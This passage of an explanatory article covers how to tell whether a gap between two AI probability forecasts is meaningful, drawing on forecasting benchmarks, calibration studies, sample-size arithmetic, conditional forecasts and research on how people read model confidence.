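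One way to check the comparison between the rain and match forecasts is to ask the model for the probabilities of rain without a home win and of a home win without rain. If its answers are coherent, these two probabilities must have the same order and the same gap as those for rain and a home win, because the case where both happen counts equally towards each. With the coherent answers in the first table, they are 0.31 and 0.23, which are again 8 points apart. If a model instead gave 0.25 and 0.30 in separate queries, its answers would imply opposite rankings of rain and a home win, and the original gap would be poor evidence of which one it treats as more likely.

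## Does a gap between two forecasts show a real difference in likelihood?

Coherent forecasts can still be wrong, so the strongest evidence about a gap comes from earlier forecasts with known outcomes. The best AI systems now forecast real events about as accurately as top human forecasters, but that accuracy is an average over many questions. A test needs about 530 outcomes at each probability to confirm that events a model puts at 72% happen more often than events it puts at 64%.

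### How accurate AI forecasts are now

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters were still ahead. It projected that AI would match them in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched them. A test of the hypothesis that the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

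The benchmark's dataset questions come from time series such as share prices, and its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and Cassi's system later became the first to rank above them on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test in some ways because many require judgment about one-off events.

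Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the human forecasts date from July 2024. It also notes that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better, and that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, resemble dataset questions. The institute had already listed the age of the human forecasts and the wide overlap between the confidence intervals as caveats, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

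Metaculus has a more recent comparison from its regular contests between professional forecasters and automated ones, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on 1 December that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a tiny lead compared with the variation between questions (two-sided p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and the professionals led a team of all 274 bots by 12.08 points, so the near-tie holds only for the best bots.

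The leading systems also do more than answer one prompt. Cassi's, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised systems.

Models that can't search for information do much less well. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the text of 3,000 Polymarket questions. On questions settled from the end of June 2025, four Claude models (versions 4.1 to 4.6) had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. A forecaster who always stated the base rate would have scored about 0.216, only 0.024 to 0.033 worse, even though the training data of the newer models may have included some of the outcomes.

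### What a good average leaves open

A good average score is weak evidence that two particular forecasts are in the right order. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.72 and a home win 0.64, but the true probabilities are 0.64 for rain and 0.72 for a home win. The model has the order wrong, but each error adds only 0.08², or 0.0064, to the expected Brier score. If a forecaster made this mistake in one pair out of ten, and no other mistakes, its average score would worsen by 0.00064.

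The outcomes also don't settle which event was more likely. If the forecasts of 0.72 and 0.64 are correct and the events are independent, both happen or neither does 56% of the time. When only one happens, it is the less likely one 41% of the time.

An average also mixes different fields. In the Polymarket test, all four Claude models had lower Brier scores on weather (0.123 to 0.166) than on sports (0.195 to 0.208). The differences between fields were several times larger than those between models, so the models' overall scores describe neither field well. The models weren't necessarily more skilful at weather, because Brier scores also depend on how uncertain the questions are.

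### Forecasts that repeat a market price

ForecastBench puts a recent market price in the prompt for each market question, so a forecaster can score fairly well by repeating it. Dominus (2026) calculated the score for this strategy in *The Copier Line*. The benchmark converts Brier scores into an index, (1 − √Brier) × 100, which is 100 for a perfect forecaster and 50 for one that always answers 50%. The table shows the figures for August 2026.

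| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The test models gained about 16 points from seeing the market price but would have done better by copying it. Of 527 forecasters with enough data, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after correcting for the 527 tests. The comparison slightly favored the market, because it used the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price in the prompt. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that the uncorrected values are fair for these two because other people had singled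 them out before the analysis.

Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. A skilled forecaster working independently would often agree with the market too, so the correlation doesn't prove that the model copied the prices. But if a model takes its 0.72 and 0.64 from market prices, the gap between them reflects the traders' opinion. That opinion may be good, but someone who has already seen the prices learns nothing new from it. If only one of the two events has a market, the two numbers come from different sources and may have different errors.

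### How many outcomes a check needs

To check a gap, one can collect many forecasts near each of the two probabilities and compare how often the events happened. The number of outcomes needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true frequencies in the two groups. The factor 7.85 is about (1.96 + 0.84)². By convention, the check should report a difference in only 5% of cases if there is none (5% significance), which gives 1.96, and should detect the real difference in 80% of cases (80% power), which gives 0.84.

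| True frequencies | Outcomes needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 85% and 95% | 140 |
| 60% and 70% | 350 |
| 64% and 72% | 530 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

Halving the gap between two probabilities roughly quadruples the number of events needed to detect it. The number is also large when the events are rare, even if one kind is twice as likely as the other. Among 2,300 events with a probability of 1%, only about 23 happen, compared with about 46 at 2%.

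ForecastBench has far too few resolved human forecasts to reach these numbers. According to Dominus, only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered have resolved. Even 57 outcomes in each group would only be enough to distinguish frequencies as far apart as 50% and 75%.

These figures assume that the outcomes are independent. A hundred forecasts of rain in neighbouring towns on the same Saturday contain far less information than a hundred forecasts for different weeks. Few forecasts will be exactly 0.72, so a check also has to group nearby numbers, such as those from 0.70 to 0.74. The result applies only to the kinds of events in the sample, so checking the rain and home-win forecasts requires weather forecasts near 0.72 and football forecasts near 0.64.

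### Rare events and extreme outcomes

The Brier score changes very little when a forecaster misjudges the probability of a rare event. If an event has a true probability of 0.1% and the forecast is 1%, the forecast is ten times too high, but the error adds only 0.009², or about 0.00008, to the expected score. The log score is more sensitive. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so lower is again better. The table shows how much each error adds to the two scores on average.

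| True probability | Forecast | Added to Brier score | Added to log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 72% | 0.0064 | 0.015 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |

By the Brier score, the 8-point error in the first row is about 80 times as bad as either tenfold error. By the log score, it is about twice as bad as forecasting 1% instead of 0.1%, and slightly worse than forecasting 0.1% instead of 1%.

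Comparing forecasters by log score still requires enough data. Suppose 100 independent events each have a probability of 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the forecaster who said 0.1% gets the better score under both rules despite being less accurate. The scores reveal the mistake only if an event happens, when that forecaster gets a worse log score for it, 6.9 instead of 4.6.

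Questions with a single threshold can also hide errors about extreme outcomes. Suppose two models give a 30% chance that an epidemic will exceed 1,000 cases. One gives a 10% chance of more than 5,000 cases, and the other gives a 10% chance of more than 5 million. If the epidemic ends with 200 cases, both models get the same Brier score on the 1,000-case question, although the second forecast was much worse.

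Merrill, Lee and Karger (*Is Capability a Liability?*, 2026) found this problem in more capable models. They asked each model for five values that the outcome would fall below with probabilities of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. They scored these with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. In one test, more capable models did worse at forecasting simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined after an intervention, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. More capable models did better (+0.61) on series that grew in a straight line before a similar fall.

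The stronger models recognised the exponential growth and extended it too far, mainly by raising the highest values in their forecasts. The same pattern appeared with real data on COVID-19, house prices, hyperinflation and 1,339 measles seasons in US states. In forecasts from a simulated game, the pattern disappeared when Merrill and colleagues converted the same answers into probabilities for ordinary thresholds and scored them with the Brier score.

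When forecasting prices in Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them but still extrapolated the growth trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. A model with a good record on ordinary yes-or-no questions can therefore still misjudge which of two extreme outcomes is more likely.

### Forecasts that begin with "if"

Sometimes the two forecasts are about the same event under different conditions. In the coherent example in the previous section, a home win had a probability of 57% if it rained and 82% if it stayed dry. The difference may be due to something other than the rain itself. Rain may be more common in winter, when more of the home side's players are injured, and the team might do just as badly on a dry winter day.

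Statisticians write the probability of Y among cases where X happens as P(Y | X), and the probability of Y if someone makes X happen as P(Y | do(X)). The two differ when something else influences both X and Y. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an example in which Claude Opus 5 estimated the chance that AI would cause a disaster with more than $1 billion in damage. Its estimate was 62% if the US passed a law by the end of 2026 to pause the training of the most advanced AI, and 8% if it did not.

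Opus 5 gave the law a 1.5% chance of passing. Its reasoning was that only a severe shock would change the government's mind so quickly, not that the law would cause disasters. The invented figures in this table assume that the law has no effect, yet they reproduce the model's answers.

| | Probability | Law passes | Disaster, with or without the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 2% | 60% | 75% |
| No shock | 98% | 0.3% | 7.5% |

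The law passes in 1.5% of cases overall, and a shock comes first in about 80% of those. The probability of a disaster given the law is therefore 0.80 × 75% + 0.20 × 7.5%, or about 62%. Without the law, shocks are rare and the probability is 8%. If the law cut the risk by a third both with and without a shock, the probability given the law would be 41%, so the law would still look about five times as dangerous as no law even though it reduces the risk.

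To isolate the effect of the law, one has to compare cases that are alike in other respects. If z stands for the circumstances that influence both the law and the disaster, then

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z)

With the figures in the table, the sum is 0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 7.5%, or 8.9%, with or without the law. Alexander reports that forecasting experts suggest this approach for AI, which could make a separate forecast for each combination of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to forecast. The result is correct only if the list of circumstances includes everything important that influences both X and Y, and leaves out the consequences of X. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

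FutureSearch uses a simpler method. It tells its forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to decide, and to forecast the outcome under each option. The company limits this to hard-to-reverse decisions that one identifiable person will make soon, and that person supplies the background. Under these conditions, the choice provides less information about the state of the world. FutureSearch bases its claim that the method works on the reasoning it has seen in the forecasts, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with outcomes.

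Two conditional forecasts are difficult to compare because only one of the two conditions occurs. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that a conditional forecast can be correct for the conditions that people can observe and wrong for the others. Forecasts are even harder to check when the conditions are rare. If each condition has a 1.5% chance of occurring, it takes about 23,000 questions to get 350 in which it occurs.

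Random variation also affects the gap when a model makes the two forecasts in separate queries. If each forecast has a typical random error of 4 points, the difference between them has a typical error of about 5.7 points. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a system that makes both forecasts together to keep them consistent. This can reduce the random variation, but it doesn't show whether the remaining difference reflects a causal effect or only a correlation.

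The Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions around late 2025, and Alexander reports that the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they partly misunderstood the task. He doesn't give the size of the difference. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions and would improve gradually.

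### Replaying a game with one change

In a computer game, researchers can observe both conditions by saving the game, changing one thing, and letting both versions continue. The institute has published a first test of this kind, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The researchers gave one civilisation either a new government or 500 extra gold, and asked nine models for forecasts with and without this information. For both changes, every model's forecasts were on average closer to the outcome of the changed game when the model knew about the change.

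A model's forecasts can improve when it is told about a change, even if it misjudges the change's effect. Suppose the change raises a civilisation's number of cities from 20 to 22. A model that predicts 15 cities without the change and 21 with it gets closer to 22, but it predicts an effect of 6 cities when the true effect is 2. In a small check with Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score was 0.169 without a condition, 0.165 with an empty condition and 0.360 with the real change of government. The content of the condition clearly mattered, but here it made the forecasts worse. Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations.

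Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, measured the effects themselves, using 475 Freeciv worlds and 11 models. They continued each saved game with a real change, with a trivial change that should make little difference (a placebo), and with no change. They then compared the difference between a model's two forecasts with the difference between the two games. Their measure of size is

1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the real effects)

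A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts no effect scores 0. The model that predicted 6 extra cities instead of 2 would score 1 − 4/2, or −1. The table shows some of the results. A score of 0 in the first column means no better than extending the trend, and in the second it means no better than the baseline for guessing the direction. The last column is 1 minus the ratio of the average shift after a placebo to the average shift after a real change, so a model that reacts equally to both scores 0.

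| Model | Ordinary forecasts | Direction of effect | Size of effect | Real change against placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.23 | −0.35 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

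Ten of the 11 models did better than the baseline at predicting the direction of an effect, but all of them did worse at predicting its size than a forecaster who always predicts no effect. GLM-5.3 made the best ordinary forecasts of numbers such as city counts, but was among the weakest at predicting whether a change would raise or lower them. Even for Claude Opus 5, a placebo shifted the forecasts 88% as much as a real change did.

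Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the errors to overreaction, though ordinary variation between two separate answers could produce some of the same shifts. GPT-5.6 Sol distinguished real changes from placebos well once it had a manual about the game and some tools, so better background knowledge may help. Without such help, a difference between the forecasts for "if X" and "if not X" is weak evidence of the direction of an effect and even weaker evidence of its size.

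The Forecasting Research Institute is working on further tests with conditional questions and with Freeciv. Replayable games would let researchers score three kinds of forecast in the same setting: forecasts of ordinary outcomes, of outcomes when a civilisation chooses a republic by itself, and of outcomes when the researchers impose one. If civilisations that choose a republic tend to be richer already, the last two kinds will have different answers, and a model that treats them as the same is confusing correlation with cause.

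Lee and colleagues also propose replaying a game from one starting position many times with different random events, so that each event has a measured frequency instead of a single yes-or-no outcome. With 530 replays, researchers could usually tell a 72% event from a 64% event in the same game. Nobody can do this for one particular Saturday in real life. Alexander expects that the differences between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in games and in real life, but this is still an assumption. Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do.

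## Why is a probability near 100% not certainty?

A probability near 100% can mean that the text is easy to predict, that the model will keep giving the same answer, or that the answer is true. These often occur together, but anyone relying on the answer needs it to be true. Even perfectly calibrated 99% predictions are wrong about 1% of the time, which is too often for some decisions.

### Predictable text and firm answers

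Token probabilities measure how predictable the text is. After "Humpty Dumpty sat on a", a model may give "wall" a probability of 0.999 because the rhyme always continues that way, not because of any fact about the world. The softmax formula gives every token a positive probability, so no token's probability reaches exactly 1, and a displayed value of 1.00 has been rounded.

A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it has learned the right one. *HACK* (2025) found high certainty in 9% to 43% of the mistakes that models made despite having learned the right answer, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples in which the wrong answer had a high token probability and the sampled answers hardly differed in meaning, so neither measure indicated the error.

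*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence reflects the correctness of its answer or its readiness to stand by it. The model first answered a multiple-choice question. In a separate query, it rated how likely its answer was to be right, either from 0 to 100 or with one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Later, it saw the question and its answer again and chose between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't know", a choice the earlier queries hadn't mentioned. Kumaran also recorded the token probability of the chosen option, calibrated by adjusting the temperature on other questions.

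Each measure then has two AUROCs, one for predicting whether the answer was right and one for predicting whether the model committed to it. The table shows two of the four models, with confidence stated from 0 to 100.

| Model and questions | Stated: right answer | Stated: commitment | Token: right answer | Token: commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
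| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-235B, SimpleQA | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Across all four models and both question sets, stated confidence predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 for phrases and 0.20 for numbers. Token probabilities predicted the two about equally well, with a median difference of 0.02.

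This difference could arise even if stated confidence measured only how likely an answer is to be right. If a model with perfectly calibrated confidence withheld every answer below 0.7, its confidence would predict its decisions perfectly but its correctness imperfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the phrase ratings that the token probability could account for. The remainder predicted correctness no better than chance (a median AUROC of 0.49) but still predicted the decision (0.64). It could be a separate readiness to commit, as Kumaran argues, or a misjudgment that affects both the rating and the decision. Either way, it can raise the stated confidence without making the answer more likely to be right.

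Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's internal activity just after it answered, before it had seen the later choice. The probes predicted the model's decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66.

The contrast with token probabilities holds only for the four models that answered without written reasoning. In four reasoning models, stated confidence again predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. But token probabilities were less useful for these models, and stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven combinations that had both measures. All eight models also withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, so a model's readiness to commit to an answer is some evidence that the answer is correct.

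### Agreement and shared errors

Nearly 100% of a model's sampled answers can also agree on a wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. Each participant sampled 50 answers per question. In all 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set, the share of samples that gave the most common answer correlated positively with whether that answer was right, but the rank correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. The table shows some of the results for GPQA.

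| Model | Average agreement | Most common answer right | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those cases | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80% | 52% | 59% | 39% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |

The largest model gave the most consistent answers, but its consistency was the least informative about whether they were right. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the answer was right 52% of the time, only slightly above its overall 48%. On 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, even though they had written their own prompts. More samples or small changes in wording would not have exposed those errors.

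Asking a second model is a better check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose three models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, all three give the right answer 34.3% of the time and the same wrong answer 0.3% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 99% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they always agree and are right only 70% of the time.

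Ding found signs of shared errors in a smaller test with three Claude models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Chance alone would produce about 5 matches, given how often each model wrongly chose each letter. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be chance (p = 0.07).

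Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Ding found that part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When he shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content as before on only 35% of 48 questions. The main audit didn't include models trained to reason, so its figures may not apply to newer models.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, reports more favourable results for agreement. It collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models on seven sets of science and mathematics questions. Of four confidence measures, only agreement among final answers was well calibrated. The models reasoned in writing, which also made agreement more reliable in Ding's audit. On multiple-choice questions, they judged each option separately, so they couldn't favour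 a letter. But three of the four options should be rejected, so many of these judgments are easier than choosing the right answer. Together, the two studies suggest that high agreement is better evidence when the model has reasoned and the format doesn't favour particular answers.

### What a true 99% allows

Even if a model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, a small chance of error matters when there are many answers. Among 1,000 answers that each have a 99% chance of being correct, about 10 are wrong. At 99.9%, about one is wrong, so a difference of less than one percentage point can mean ten times as many errors.

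Errors also accumulate when a task has several steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, all ten succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the whole task to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. If failures tend to happen together, the task's success rate is higher than 60%, up to a maximum of 95%. If they tend to happen on different attempts, the success rate can fall as low as 50%.

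How high a probability needs to be depends on what is at stake. Suppose an action gains G if the answer is right and loses L if it is wrong. With a probability p of being right, the average result is

pG − (1 − p)L

If an action gains G with probability p and otherwise loses L, its expected value is pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive only if p is greater than L/(G + L). An action that gains 1 or loses 99 therefore needs a probability of success above 99%.

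| Answers that are right | Errors in 1,000 actions | Average result per action |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | +0.9 |
| 99.5% | 5 | +0.5 |
| 99% | 10 | 0 |
| 98.5% | 15 | −0.5 |
| 97% | 30 | −2 |
| 79% | 210 | −20 |

At a stated 99.5%, the action appears to gain 0.5 on average. But if only 98.5% of the answers with that number are right, it loses 0.5 on average. This one-point error is small compared with those researchers have measured. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of 0.025 on MMLU-Pro, and an overestimate of that size would mean that a stated 99.5% was really 97%. The last row uses the success rate of the answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave with a stated 100%.

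The same calibration error is harmless in many other decisions. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for acting on an answer is 50%, and it hardly matters whether the true probability is 99.5% or 98.5%.

### How people read confidence

People often see no probability and have to judge an answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 participants could do this with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants read a question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

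Participants who saw ordinary explanations tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, while scores from the models' token probabilities, which participants couldn't see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar effect. Seeing an AI's answer raised participants' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding its explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but didn't make them more accurate.

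Wording can help if it reflects the model's own score. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When they kept only cases where the phrase matched the token-based score, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve.

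People can also misunderstand confidence numbers and labels. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence labels. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to check it herself.

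Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as 85% or 30%. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same small amount, so they were poor at detecting errors and gave little weight to the chatbot's confidence.

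With feedback, people can learn to correct for an overconfident model. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 participants use only an AI's confidence to predict whether it was right, and told them the result after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When low confidence meant the AI was more likely to be right, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

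Li and Steyvers made the confidence signal unusually informative. Someone who used it perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. Outside an experiment, users often don't find out whether an answer was right. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), an assistant that answered questions about videos started giving wrong answers without warning. Participants who hadn't watched the relevant parts were right only about 20% of the time, but their confidence hardly changed. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong.

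### Choosing which answers to check

A probability that is too unreliable to act on can still help someone decide what to check first, if the model tends to give right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. The probabilities don't need to be calibrated.

*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) tested this on a model that read patient records to identify when treatment had moved to a new stage. To reduce the remaining errors to 5%, clinicians would have to review 81.9% of patients in random order, 62.2% if they started with the patients for whom the model stated the lowest confidence, or 44.6% if they used a more elaborate selection method.

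Three other studies report how many errors a review would find. *Pinocchio* (2026) scores a model's answers without access to its token probabilities. *EviSearch* (2026) uses two AI agents to extract data from clinical trials and sends a reviewer the entries on which they disagree. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) compares Claude Opus's confidence alone with its confidence plus other evidence. For comparison, reviewing a random share of the answers would find about the same share of the errors.

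| Study and signal | Answers reviewed | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| *Pinocchio*, lowest scores | 50% | 83% |
| *EviSearch*, disagreement | 15.6% | 40% |
| *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, confidence alone | 49% | 69% |
| *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, combined evidence | 79% | 87% |

All four signals did better than random checking. The combined evidence found more errors than confidence alone, but mainly because it flagged many more cases for review. It beat random checking by only 8 points, compared with 20 for confidence alone.

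Confident errors are the hardest to find by reviewing low-scoring answers. On questions about financial documents, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that reviewing the 20% of answers with the lowest scores caught only 7% to 25% of confident errors when the scores came from the models' outputs, and 26% to 40% when they came from probes of the models' internal activity. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) found that confidence was close to useless for separating right from wrong answers on a hard multilingual test, where even high-confidence answers were often wrong. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) points out that moving the threshold can't fix a score that doesn't distinguish serious errors from right answers.

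A signal can be useful for choosing which answers to check but too weak to justify acting without a check. *Pinocchio* labelled 571 answers as reliable, and 27 of them (4.7%) were wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for a first draft that someone will read again, but an action that gains 1 when the answer is right and loses 99 when it is wrong would lose 3.7 on average.

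## How can two probabilities be tested and made comparable?

Asking the model both questions several times shows whether the gap between 0.72 and 0.64 is larger than the random variation in its answers. Further checks show whether the probabilities change with a question's meaning or only with its wording. Correcting an error that appears in every answer requires data on past outcomes, or at least a different kind of evidence from the model, such as a direct comparison or its confidence in rival answers.

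### Ask both questions the same way, several times

The user should first keep constant everything that can change the stated probability without changing the forecast, including the model version, the temperature, the scale, the answer format and the text around the question. The user should then ask each question in several wordings, each time in a new session, and average the answers to each question.

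The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the answers to the two questions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.06. With one answer to each question, the standard error is 0.085, so a gap of 0.08 is less than one standard error. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about 35% of the time even if the model's average answers were equal. With five answers to each question, the standard error is 0.038 and the gap is 2.1 standard errors, which would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time. If the user has to estimate the standard deviations from the same ten answers, that figure rises to about 7%.

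The real spread can be smaller or larger than 0.06. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports results from a forecasting system that searches the web and was run five times on each question. On questions from prediction markets, the standard deviation of its forecasts averaged 0.094 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.105 with Gemini 3 Flash. Requiring the system to keep a structured summary of the evidence and its current probability reduced these figures to 0.030 and 0.032. With GPT-5.4, the same requirement increased the standard deviation slightly. The system saw the market price, which probably kept the forecasts closer together. On one question from another test, the standard deviation was 0.20 because different searches found different evidence.

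| Standard deviation of the answers | Standard error, one answer each | Standard error, five answers each | Answers per question for a gap of 0.08 to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.042 | 0.019 | 2 |
| 0.06 | 0.085 | 0.038 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 0.141 | 0.063 | 13 |
| 0.20 | 0.283 | 0.126 | 50 |

Using the same wordings for both questions can make the test much more sensitive, because a wording that raises one answer often raises the other. In this invented example, the answers to each question have a standard deviation of about 0.06.

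| Wording | Rain | Home win | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.025. Dividing this by √5 gives a standard error of 0.011 instead of 0.038, so the gap is now seven standard errors.

Averaging usually makes forecasts more accurate too. If an event happens, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 have Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average forecast, 0.7, has a better score of 0.09. Murphy proves that the average forecast never scores worse than the separate forecasts do on average. Yuan, Alur and colleagues averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1 and improved its Brier score by 6.6%.

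Averaging can't remove an error that all the answers share. If a model overestimates the chance of rain by 10 points however the question is worded, a thousand answers will average 0.72 when the right figure is 0.62. The standard error of that average would be only 0.002, because it measures how much the answers differ from each other, not how far they are from the right figure. Subtracting one forecast from the other removes the error only if it is the same in both.

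In the data collected by Dai and colleagues, averaging ten forecasts from Qwen3-32B improved the ranking, raising the AUROC from 0.661 to 0.700, but lowered the ECE only from 0.111 to 0.097.

### Check what changes the score

A useful score should stay the same when only the wording of the prompt or the answer changes, and it should move when the answer means something else. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) turned these requirements into three tests in *Calibration Is Not Enough*:

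- **Robustness:** keep the answer, reword the prompt, and measure the standard deviation of the score.
- **Stability:** keep the prompt, sample several answers with the same meaning, and measure the standard deviation of their scores.
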